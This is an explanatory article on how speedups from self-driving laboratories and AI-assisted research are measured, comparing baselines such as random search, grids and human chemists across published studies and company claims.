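The enhancement factor also has a ceiling, equal to the best possible result divided by the median one, which Adesiji and colleagues call the contrast. If the best recipe yields 92% and the median recipe 46%, no strategy can score above 2. The factor depends on where the scale puts zero. A melting point of 80 °C is 1.33 times one of 60 °C, but in kelvin the ratio is 1.06. The acceleration factor is the same on either scale.

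Both ratios count experiments rather than rounds, so they don't measure time. A laboratory with a 160-well plate could run all 160 random experiments in one round. If a round takes a day, random search reaches 80% in one day, while an optimiser that chooses one experiment at a time takes 20 days.

### Thirty-three factors

To find out how large the gains usually are, Adesiji and colleagues searched the Scopus database for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies. Only about 40% compared their performance with any reference. The published acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Teams with disappointing comparisons may be less likely to publish them, so the typical gain could be smaller.

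Their table lists 33 speedup factors, of which only seven come from comparing two physical campaigns. Another 19 come from replaying old data, where the program looks up a result that someone has already measured instead of running the experiment. Replaying takes little time, and the best answer is known, but the program can choose only among recipes in the dataset. The last seven use results calculated by computer.

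Grouping the 33 factors by reference shows how much that choice matters:

| Reference | Number of factors | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or another evenly spread plan | 6 | 35 |
| Another search algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |
| Random search | 19 | 5 |
| A person | 2 | 1.3 |

The groups cover different problems, so the reference may not explain the whole difference between them. But the survey's conclusion that these laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling is based on all four groups combined. The median speedup against random search alone is 5.

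The two comparisons with people are particularly weak evidence. One involves a single variable, the temperature of a synthesis. Human experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, and Bayesian optimisation took ten once its own settings were suitable. The other compares random search with a human, so it does not test an optimiser.

Adesiji and colleagues also report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of settings, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". This is plausible because a model can learn that some settings have little effect, while random search cannot. However, the table supports the trend only weakly. The median factor is 2.5 for problems with up to three settings, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five or more. Among the 19 comparisons with random search, the median barely rises, from 5 in the first two groups to 6.2 in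 the third.

The enhancement factor followed a more regular pattern, peaking at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 40 to 80 for a recipe with four settings. Before the peak, the model has too little data to guide the search, and afterwards random search catches up. The coating laboratory Ada ran about 63 experiments in each of its four campaigns, or 16 per setting. Steeper responses take more experiments to reach the peak. It is useful for planning but not for deciding when to stop, because an optimiser can keep finding better recipes while its lead over random search shrinks.

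The peak enhancement factor varied widely, mainly because researchers use the term for two different measures. Studies that compared the best result each strategy found reported factors between 1 and 2, while studies that counted the good candidates each strategy found reported factors of up to 23.

### Sixty-nine random trials

Random search is the most common reference partly because its performance is easy to calculate. If a fraction q of all conditions is good enough, the chance that n random trials all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of trials with an even chance of success:

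| Target | Random trials for an even chance |
|---|---|
| Top 5% of conditions | 14 |
| Top 1% | 69 |
| Top 0.1% | 693 |
| Top 0.01% | 6,931 |

Random search needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of reaching the top 1% of possible conditions, whether it varies two settings or twenty. This limits the acceleration factor. A model-guided search with four settings might begin with ten experiments chosen without the model. Even if the eleventh lands in the top 1%, the factor is only about 6. A factor of 100 against random search requires a much rarer target.

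The number of settings affects what "top 1%" means. If the top 1% of conditions form a single block, that block covers 1% of the range when there is one setting, 32% of each range when there are four, and 63% when there are ten. With many settings, a recipe in the top 1% may therefore be far from the best one, so a target that sounds demanding can be quite easy to reach.

The acceleration factor also depends on the ranges the researchers choose. If they double the range of each of four settings and the added conditions are all useless, random search needs 16 times as many trials. An optimiser would also need more, but probably not 16 times as many, so its acceleration factor would rise without any improvement in the software.

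Luck makes a single comparison between an optimiser and random search unreliable. Random search has a 10% chance of reaching the top 1% within 11 trials, and a 10% chance of still missing it after 229. Against an optimiser that takes 23 trials, one random campaign could easily yield a speedup factor of 0.5 or 10. Simulations can average over hundreds of campaigns, but few laboratories can repeat a physical one that often.

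### One grid, three speedups

A grid has a different weakness, because researchers decide how fine to make it. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared an optimiser with a grid for the 3D-printed plastic barrels that the group later used to test simulations. The grid had 600 designs, and the robots printed and crushed three copies of each, or 1,800 barrels. The team fitted a model to the results to predict the toughest design.

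Three optimiser-guided campaigns of 100 tests each found designs that outperformed those from the 1,800-test grid. To check this, the team printed ten copies of each winning design. The grid took 18 times as many tests as each campaign, so the acceleration factor was 18.

In a further campaign, several printers worked in parallel. The predicted best design matched the grid's after 12 hours and 32 tests, a factor of 56, and was better than the grid's after 24 hours and 64 tests, a factor of 28. The survey's table lists the 18 and the 56 as separate entries, though both describe the same grid and barrels. The 18 is for finding a better design than the grid's, and the 56 is for finding an equally good one.

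The 32 tests behind the larger figure came from the first 12 hours, when the program tested wherever its model was least certain rather than searching for tough barrels. This rule spreads experiments out much as a grid does, so the factor of 56 probably shows mainly that the grid was far larger than needed for this purpose. Halving the grid's spacing would have multiplied the number of grid tests, and therefore the factor, by about 16.

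The grid was still useful because it mapped the whole range of designs, and later researchers have reused the data to test new algorithms. Gongora and colleagues point out that they ran more than 2,500 experiments to show that 32 were enough, which explains why so few laboratories make physical comparisons.

When the reference is a full grid, a harder target lowers the acceleration factor, because the search needs more experiments while the grid stays the same size. *Accelerating the design of lattice structures using machine learning* reports 50 simulated campaigns with two targets. The search took 50 simulations to reach 90% of the best performance, 81% fewer than the grid, and 94 simulations to reach 95%, 65% fewer. The factor therefore fell from about 5 to about 3. It would normally have risen if the reference had been random search.

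Another entry in the survey shows that the experiment count for the tested strategy also needs checking. A laboratory that adjusted nine settings to make quantum dots ran 150 experiments spread evenly across the possible settings, then found a better result after four rounds of optimisation. The table lists a speedup of 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4. But the optimiser had learned from those 150 results. Counting them would bring its total to 154 experiments, compared with 150 for the evenly spread search, so there would be no speedup.

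### Where the factor of 100 came from

The largest speedup factor in the survey comes from the coating laboratory Ada. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a model to the results of their four physical campaigns, then ran the optimiser and random search 1,000 times each on the model instead of on the robot.

They measured progress by hypervolume, the area under the Pareto front. In simulations without noise, the optimiser covered more area with fewer than 100 experiments than random search did with 10,000, which is where the factor of 100 comes from. At Ada's rate of two samples an hour, 10,000 experiments would take about seven months. After 25 experiments in the same simulations, the optimiser had covered only about twice as much area as random search.

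The optimiser had some advantages in this test. The simulated coatings came from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the optimiser uses, so its assumption that results vary smoothly was correct. One of Ada's two goals, a low oven temperature, was a setting that the program could choose directly, so it only had to learn about conductivity. When MacLeod and colleagues added realistic noise, the optimiser still beat random search, but by less. The factor of 100 is sound for a smooth, noise-free model of Ada's coatings, but it does not measure how much faster the laboratory found them.

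### Replaying 2,121 catalysts

Complete sets of real measurements avoid many of these problems. *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) used four sets of catalysts for the oxygen-producing half of water splitting. Each set contains 2,121 catalysts, covering all mixtures of up to four metals out of six in steps of 10%. Robots had already measured every catalyst, so the team knew which 21 in each set made up the top 1%.

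They ran each search 50 times from different random starts. On the first set, they compared three models: a Gaussian process, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a group of simple linear models. The acceleration factor over random search depended more on the goal than on the model:

| Goal | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance of finding one top catalyst | 3 for the random forest, below 2 for the others |
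| A 90% chance of finding one top catalyst | 2 to 5 |
| Finding 50% or 90% of all the top catalysts | 10 or more in many runs, 4 to 6 for the linear models |

Random search explains much of this difference. It has an even chance of finding one top catalyst after about 69 tests, before a model has learned much. But to find 80% of the top catalysts, it has to test about 80% of the set, or 1,700 catalysts. The two better models typically needed about 100 tests, 17 times fewer.

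A third goal was to predict the activity of every catalyst, including the bad ones. For this goal, choosing tests with a model was usually no better than choosing them at random unless the laboratory could test a large share of the set. Searches that favoured promising catalysts did worse than random choice because they collected little data on the rest. In the worst combinations of method and goal, the acceleration factor fell below 0.05, so the guided search needed more than 20 times as many experiments as random choice.

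Rohr and colleagues conclude that guided search can speed up catalyst discovery by a factor of up to about 20, but not yet by the orders of magnitude people expected. They note that this speedup applies only to the final electrical measurement, which happens one catalyst at a time. A printer makes all 2,121 mixtures together, and they share a ten-hour heat treatment and two hours of ageing, so the gain for the whole procedure is smaller.

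Replays of other materials show a similar range. Random search would need about 480 tests to find 80% of the toughest 5% of the 600 barrel designs. A Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each setting needed about 75, and one with a single length scale for all settings needed about 170. The acceleration factor is therefore 6.4 or 2.8, depending on a choice that many users leave to the software's defaults.

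Guided search found up to eight times as many of the best barrels as random search after the same number of tests. On four smaller datasets, covering polymer blends, silver nanoparticles, perovskites and printed shapes, its largest advantage was two- to fourfold. An optimiser had guided part of the data collection for these four, so they probably contained an unusually high share of good samples, which helps random search. Thinning the barrel data in the same way also reduced the advantage, which supports this explanation.

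### Fifty chemists

None of these replays compares an optimiser with a skilled person. Shields, Stevens and colleagues made that comparison in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, using an online game. Experts from industry and academia tried to improve the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two ring-shaped molecules. There were more than 1,700 possible combinations of conditions, and the players received yields the team had measured in the laboratory.

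The survey by Adesiji and colleagues describes results from 50 chemists and 50 runs of the optimiser, with up to 100 experiments each. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were on average 15% higher than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them. It consistently achieved yields above 99%, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

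The acceleration factor for this result depends on the target yield. It would be below 1 for a modest yield that the chemists reached in their first five experiments, and at least 2 for the best conditions, which the optimiser found within 50 experiments and the chemists had not found after 100. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments, asking a chemist to choose them may well be better.

The chemists presumably led early because of what they already knew about similar reactions, which supports letting people choose the first few experiments. The game restricted the chemists to a fixed list of conditions. At work, they could have looked for the cause of a poor yield, or tried a catalyst not on the list.

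### For and against random baselines

Rohr and colleagues acknowledge that chemists rarely choose experiments at random, so a speedup over random search does not measure how much an optimiser would improve on ordinary practice. A comparison with human choices would be more relevant, but it takes up experts' time, and the result depends on who takes part, since an optimiser that beats ten students may not beat a specialist.

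Random search is a useful baseline because any laboratory can repeat it, and it can stop at any point without leaving part of the range untested, as an unfinished grid does. It is also often harder to beat than a grid. *Building a “Hello World” for self-driving labs* reports that, in a small teaching laboratory that mixes coloured light, grid search is typically the least efficient method, Bayesian optimisation the most efficient, and random search in between. Milad Abolhasani, whose group builds flow reactors for quantum dots, wants researchers to test their selection software against a baseline such as random sampling, according to NC State.

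A shared baseline also lets readers combine results from separate studies. Adesiji and colleagues point out that acceleration factors multiply if they refer to the same target. If a standard optimiser needs a fifth as many experiments as random search, and a new one needs half as many as the standard one, the new one has an acceleration factor of 10 over random search. The factors can be multiplied only if the studies use the same problem and the same ranges.

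Random search is a good minimum test, since software that cannot beat it is not worth using. A laboratory deciding whether to change how it works should compare the software with its current method.

### Information per unit of cost

Both factors give credit only for finding a better result. An experiment that rules out half of the possible recipes counts for nothing if its own yield is poor. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes to measure learning directly:

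return on experiment = ΔI/C

ΔI is the information gained, for example the drop in the entropy of the model's predictions, and C is the cost. The cost can include time, chemicals, money, environmental impact and the computing used to choose the experiment. Researchers can report a separate figure for each resource or combine the figures into one using stated weights.

Separate figures are more informative, as the earlier phase-change search shows, with one round a week:

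| Tests per round | Information per test | Information per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.67 bits | 2 bits |
| 31 | 0.16 bits | 5 bits |

Running 31 tests at a time is the worst plan when samples are scarce but the best when time is short, because larger batches need more tests but finish sooner. An acceleration factor would reflect only the extra tests, not the time saved.

ΔI usually comes from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be wrong. When the program fitted a straight line to a curved response, its estimated uncertainty kept shrinking while its predictions stayed wrong, so it would have scored well by this measure. The proposal therefore requires researchers to report how well calibrated the model is before anyone relies on the score. Researchers could instead measure ΔI as the improvement in predicting results that the model has not seen, which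 is harder to get wrong but uses up some experiments as a test set.

A laboratory looking for one good recipe does not need all the information it could gain, so the measure works best as an addition to existing ones. *Return on Experiment* presents it that way.

### A decade in four months

Companies often state speedups without giving enough detail to calculate any of these measures. Yoneda Labs' *Yoneda Optimize* gives more detail than most. It advertises software that optimises reactions three times faster, and includes results for the palladium reaction from the chemists' game. On that reaction, Bayesian optimisation reached full yield in 40 experiments, compared with the 50 to 60 that chemists often need, which is a speedup of 1.25 to 1.5 times.

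Lila Sciences, an American company that builds automated laboratories, has claimed a much larger speedup. Brodsky's article *The scientific sprint*, published by IBM, quotes Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, as saying that the company's system took four months to find new catalysts that produce hydrogen without platinum-group metals. He said experts had estimated that conventional methods would take a decade. Taken literally, this is a 30-fold speedup.

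The ten-year reference is an estimate, not the length of an actual campaign. The article does not name the experts or explain what they thought the decade would involve. A small university group making one catalyst at a time might need ten years, but a laboratory with a printer like the one used for the 2,121-catalyst datasets would not make them one at a time. The decade might also include durability tests and scaling up, which the four months may not. The article also does not specify how active or stable a catalyst had to be to count as found, so the two periods cannot be compared against a common target.

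Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from choosing better experiments and how much from having more equipment. Lila had raised $200 million and says it runs thousands of experiments at once. Thirty ordinary laboratories sharing the work might also finish a ten-year search in four months, if the experiments did not depend on each other's results. A fairer test would use the same robots for the same four months to run experiments chosen at random or spread evenly across the options, then compare the best catalysts found by each method.

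Lila has the expertise for such a test. John Gregoire, one of the researchers behind the 2,121-catalyst benchmark, is now its chief autonomous science officer. Lila also claims, according to Scientific American, that it developed an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort in the field. The magazine calls this a company case study, not an independently established benchmark. This comparison is at least with a real project, but the leading effort may have had to solve problems whose solutions later developers could read about.

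## From faster experiments to faster research

The steps of a project speed up by very different amounts, so a large speedup in one step isn't enough to predict when the project will finish. Kavalsky and colleagues calculated the overall speedup for a catalyst search by timing each step twice, once with a researcher doing it by hand and once with software. Their "experiments" were quantum-mechanical calculations, so better computing could in principle shorten every step.

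### Six quick tasks and two slow calculations

The test case was to calculate how strongly OH, a fragment of a water molecule, sticks to a copper surface with one atom replaced by nickel. The researcher had to build a model of the surface, find the places where OH could sit, put it there and write instructions for a supercomputer. The supercomputer then moved the atoms in small steps until they settled into a stable arrangement.

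| Step | By hand | With software | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the surface | 16 minutes | 2 seconds | about 500 |
| Finding the binding sites | 10 minutes | 1 second | about 1,000 |
| Placing the OH | 9 minutes | 1 second | about 1,000 |
| Writing the instructions | 9 minutes | 1 second | about 1,000 |
| Collecting the results | 3 minutes | 9 seconds | about 20 |
| Working out the binding strength | 2 minutes | 1 second | about 100 |
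| Calculation for the bare surface | 21 hours | 18.5 hours | 1.1 |
| Calculation with OH | 46 hours | 20 hours | 2.3 |
| Waiting for someone to notice that a job has stopped | 9 hours | None | – |

Software cut the time for the first six tasks from 49 minutes by hand to 15 seconds, a speedup of about 200-fold. This saved less time than the 1.1-fold speedup of the bare-surface calculation, which saved two and a half hours.

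The calculation with OH improved mainly because the software started from a better guess. It estimated the height of the OH from the sizes of the neighbouring atoms, and the atoms then settled in about 16 steps instead of 33.

The nine hours of waiting come from a simple model of a researcher's week. Kavalsky and colleagues assumed that a job can stop at any time, and that the researcher notices after an average of one hour during the working day, three in the evening, five overnight and 24 at the weekend. The weekday average is about three hours, so weekends cause three-quarters of the delay. Checking jobs as often at weekends as on weekdays would remove most of the delay without any automation.

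### How the factors combine

One catalyst can require about 200 calculations, each with molecules in different positions. Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that each calculation takes 72 hours by hand, including delays, and 20 hours with software. Faster calculation from a better starting guess accounts for 26 of the 52 hours saved. The other 26 were presumably spent waiting for someone to attend to the job, which would fit its stopping about three times.

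Cutting the time from 72 hours to 20 is a 3.6-fold speedup. Guided search found all 33 suitable catalysts in a set of about 300 within 100 calculations, about three times faster than random choice. Together, the two speedups make the project about ten times faster. By the same figures, making only the six quick tasks instant would shorten the project by less than 0.01%.

A surrogate model raises the estimated speedup to 15–20 times. It is trained on 10–25% of the calculations and predicts the rest in seconds. This gain can't be multiplied by the gain from guided search, because both avoid many of the same calculations. Choosing the training catalysts carefully also added little, since a model trained on randomly chosen catalysts was about as accurate as one trained on those with the most uncertain predictions.

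The largest speedups do save the researcher a lot of time. There are about 900 possible alloys of this type, and at 49 minutes of preparation and analysis each, they would take a researcher 18 working weeks. Kavalsky and colleagues distinguish this researcher time from project time, which determines when the answer arrives.

Automation can save less time in a physical laboratory. If the 46-hour calculation were a chemical process, a better starting guess could not shorten it, and removing the delays would only cut each test from 72 hours to 46. With the same threefold improvement in search, the project would go about five times faster instead of ten. Kavalsky and colleagues add that a new step in a computational project needs only more computing, while a new physical step may need materials, deliveries, instruments and space.

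### The 100-day campaign, completed

The invented coating campaign shows how the savings combine in a physical laboratory. Each of its 100 rounds takes 24 hours: 4 of deciding, 12 of handling and delay, and 8 of physical process. The changes below build on each other:

| Change | Experiments | Rounds | Hours per round | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 24 | 100 days | 1 |
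| No deciding or handling time | 100 | 100 | 8 | 33 days | 3 |
| Acceleration factor of 6 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 5.7 days | 18 |
| Batches of four | 17 | 5 | 8 | 1.7 days | 60 |

The acceleration factor of 6 is the median from published studies, and it would probably be lower in a comparison with experienced chemists. With a factor of 3, the campaign would need 34 experiments in nine rounds, which would take three days, and the speedup would be 33. The last row also assumes that running experiments in batches doesn't increase the number needed. If choosing four at a time raised that number from 17 to 24, the campaign would take two days.

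Computation and equipment contribute about equally to the 60-fold speedup. Computation alone would remove the time people spend deciding and cut the number of experiments to 17, but people would still handle every sample, so the campaign would take 14 days, a speedup of 7. Equipment alone would remove the handling and run four experiments at once, but people would still spend four hours deciding in each of 25 rounds, so the campaign would take 12.5 days, a speedup of 8. A laboratory that has less handling to remove, or that already runs experiments in large batches, would get more of its gain from computation.

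The 40 hours that remain are all physical process, though a better plan could still reduce the number of rounds.

Now suppose the automated laboratory takes 180 days to set up:

| Campaigns | By hand | Automated, with set-up | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 182 days | 0.55 |
| 2 | 200 days | 183 days | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 days | 197 days | 5 |
| 100 | 10,000 days | 347 days | 29 |

The first campaign finishes later than it would have by hand, but each later one takes less than two days. If each new question needs 30 days of rebuilding, however, later campaigns take almost 32 days and the speedup falls from 60-fold to about threefold. Halving the rebuilding time would then save 15 days per campaign, compared with less than one day from halving the experimental time.

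### Ideas that make a campaign unnecessary

These figures assume that the campaign is necessary. A chemist who could work out the best recipe from theory would need only one experiment to confirm it. That would take eight hours instead of 100 days, a 300-fold speedup, which is more than robots and an optimiser achieve in this example.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". He argues that most Nobel Prizes in biology rewarded people for connecting previously separate areas, and that brute force would only find a slightly better drug. Lila is building AI for scientific reasoning, so Beam has a commercial interest in this argument.

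In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks such AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

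Amodei argues that these discoveries depend on skill because a small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly. He also argues that many could have come sooner. His example, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, is weaker evidence for this than it looks. CRISPR comes from a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed in the 1980s and took another 25 years to turn into a tool. But at first they had seen only a strange pattern of repeated DNA, and they needed experiments to establish that it helps bacteria fight viruses and how it cuts DNA. Better thinking might have prompted those experiments earlier, but it could not have replaced them.

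Amodei accepts that intelligence is limited by the speed of cells and animals, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. Over longer periods, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on animals.

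His prediction is about how often discoveries happen, not how long each one takes. If ten projects run side by side, a field can make ten times as many discoveries even though no project finishes sooner. If they ran one after another, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speedup only if at least nine-tenths of the present time could be shortened. The prediction therefore depends on having enough laboratories, animals and staff to run many more projects at once, or on needing far fewer experiments for each discovery.

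AI is already reducing the number of experiments needed in one part of drug design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Two of the company's Claude models succeeded against 14 of 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026) reports 354 working binders from 1,320 designs. On one target, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in a competition.

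At those rates, a laboratory would have to test 6 of the model's designs, or 80 of the human designs, for a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. But 80 designs fit on one 96-well plate and can be tested together, so most of the time saved on such a target is the specialist's weeks of design work. Better designs would save more laboratory time on molecules that take months or years to make, and Coley says many do.

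The gain is also larger when each attempt lasts years. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complained to Scientific American of a 90% failure rate. He sees two solutions, either automating to make many more attempts or building better models of disease so that fewer fail. At a 90% failure rate, one success takes ten attempts on average, and reducing the rate to 80% would halve that number.

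### Grants, mice and paperwork

Blekhman argues that thinking is rarely what slows biomedical research. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most applicants spend years revising and resubmitting. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some experiments produce no useful result until the mice are old. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

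Blekhman's 5% is illustrative rather than measured, and it covers only reading and forming hypotheses. The 73% from Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey counts far more of the work as cognitive and would allow up to a 3.7-fold speedup.

Many of the delays on Blekhman's list come from institutions rather than biology. A grant decision can take a year, though no physical process requires it to, and he argues that deciding within four weeks would help far more than analysing data ten times faster. He expects large gains from AI eventually, but only after funders, universities and journals change how they work.

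Amodei replies that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points out that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months. A better drug can therefore shorten a step that looks purely institutional, although patients still have to take it long enough to show whether it works.

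Anthropic's own drug programmes offer some early evidence. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes these programmes, which target rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and work with six partner organisations. Long Yue's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that one muscular dystrophy treatment began at a company with a single employee, who used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. The treatment went from an idea to encouraging first results in mice in under 18 months, and Anthropic then bought the company.

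Claude drafted a regulatory document for one of the partners in four hours, a task that usually takes people about three months. Yet the muscular dystrophy treatment will not be ready for human trials until late 2028 at the earliest. Nobody ran the same programme without AI, so we can't calculate a speedup, but the dates show that drafting and coordination can become very fast while the whole programme still takes years.

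Anthropic has also started doing physical experiments, in a biology laboratory that Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) revealed in September. Drug companies expect smaller gains than Amodei does. Roche said that AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, according to Scientific American. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, which would be a speedup of 1.5.

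### From design to mouse data in a day

Both sides have to account for Capable, a San Francisco start-up. Blekhman writes that it announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the system's six parts designs drugs. The others are machine-learning infrastructure, rapid synthesis, quality control, cell tests and mouse tests. The company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby.

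*Founding Chemist*, a job advert that appears to be from Capable, outlines a working day in which the chemist finishes making and checking a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, by 3 pm. Colleagues test it on cells at 4 pm and inject it into mice at 5 pm, and the first data arrive by 8 pm. Software analyses the results overnight and helps design the next version. According to the advert, most biotechnology companies take weeks to get from synthesis to animal data.

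Some of this speed comes from staffing. Capable Labs' *Associate Scientist, Peptide Chemistry (Night Shift)* (2026) is an advert for someone to make peptides overnight for testing the next day. Another advert, apparently from the same employer, *Founding Scientist (In-Vivo)*, describes a hypothetical scientist phoning a supplier about a late equipment delivery.

Capable's example fits poorly with the view that intelligence is the scarce input, because most of what it built was a faster laboratory. *Founding Chemist* reports more than 270 designed candidates but only 79 syntheses in six months, so the company could already design candidates much faster than it could make them. The 79 syntheses average one every 2.3 days, so the one-day cycle was probably not yet routine.

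But Capable also shows that much of the usual delay is avoidable. Getting procedures approved in advance means waiting for approval once, during set-up, instead of in every round, and having an animal facility in the same building removes a queue. Blekhman is right that these changes explain the 24 hours, but a company can choose to make them, and they make fast thinking more valuable. Suppose a person takes a week to design each new candidate. Instant design would make the whole cycle 1.3 times as fast if making and testing the candidate takes three weeks, and 8 times as fast if it takes one day.

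Quick answers may also lead to better ideas. A-Lab's Gerbrand Ceder told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get one quickly tend to ask different questions.

Capable's one-day cycle works because a machine can assemble a peptide within hours and the first mouse measurements come soon after the injection. Three hours is enough to see how quickly a peptide starts to leave the blood, but not whether it slows a chronic disease or causes harm after a year.

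### Three kinds of work

How far a campaign can shrink depends largely on how long the physical process takes and whether an early measurement predicts its result. Suppose that three searches each need five rounds, with no time lost to deciding or handling:

| Kind of work | Example | One full test | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests with smooth responses | Making coatings | 8 hours | 1.7 days |
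| Slow processes with early signals | Battery life | 40 days, or 4 days with early prediction | 20 days, plus 40 to check the winner |
| Slow processes without early signals | Side effects that appear only after a year | 1 year | 5 years |

Self-driving laboratories help most when tests are quick and responses are smooth, and set-up then soon becomes the largest part of the total time. Even if the response is not smooth and only one of 1,024 recipes works, a laboratory that runs 96 quick tests at a time can try them all in 11 rounds.

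Projects that study **slow processes with early signals** can also become much shorter, but the final check limits the speedup. Five rounds of battery tests run to the end would take 200 days. Predicting results early and fully testing only the winner makes the project 3.3 times faster. Even if the search took no time, the 40-day check would limit the speedup to a factor of 5. A company can skip the check if a wrong answer would do little harm, as may be the case when it is choosing which prototype to build next, but not when it is promising customers a ten-year battery.

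For **slow processes without early signals**, a laboratory can save time only by running fewer rounds of experiments. If a round takes a year, the laboratory can finish in one year by testing many candidates at once, but it has to choose them all before seeing any results. Knowledge is especially valuable here because it raises the chance that the first batch contains a good candidate. If ten independent candidates each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If better theory raises each candidate's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%, and the laboratory will rarely need a second year.

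The largest saving for such work would come from finding an early signal. Amodei suggests that a reliable biological marker of ageing might be the most important step towards longer human lives, because researchers could then test treatments without waiting decades to see how long people live. AI might find a candidate marker quickly by analysing existing data. To show that the marker predicts lifespan, researchers need data on people who have already grown old, which long-running health studies may be able to supply from stored blood samples. It is harder to show that a treatment which improves the marker also lengthens life. Old samples cannot reveal the effects of a new drug, so at least one group of patients would have to take it for many years.
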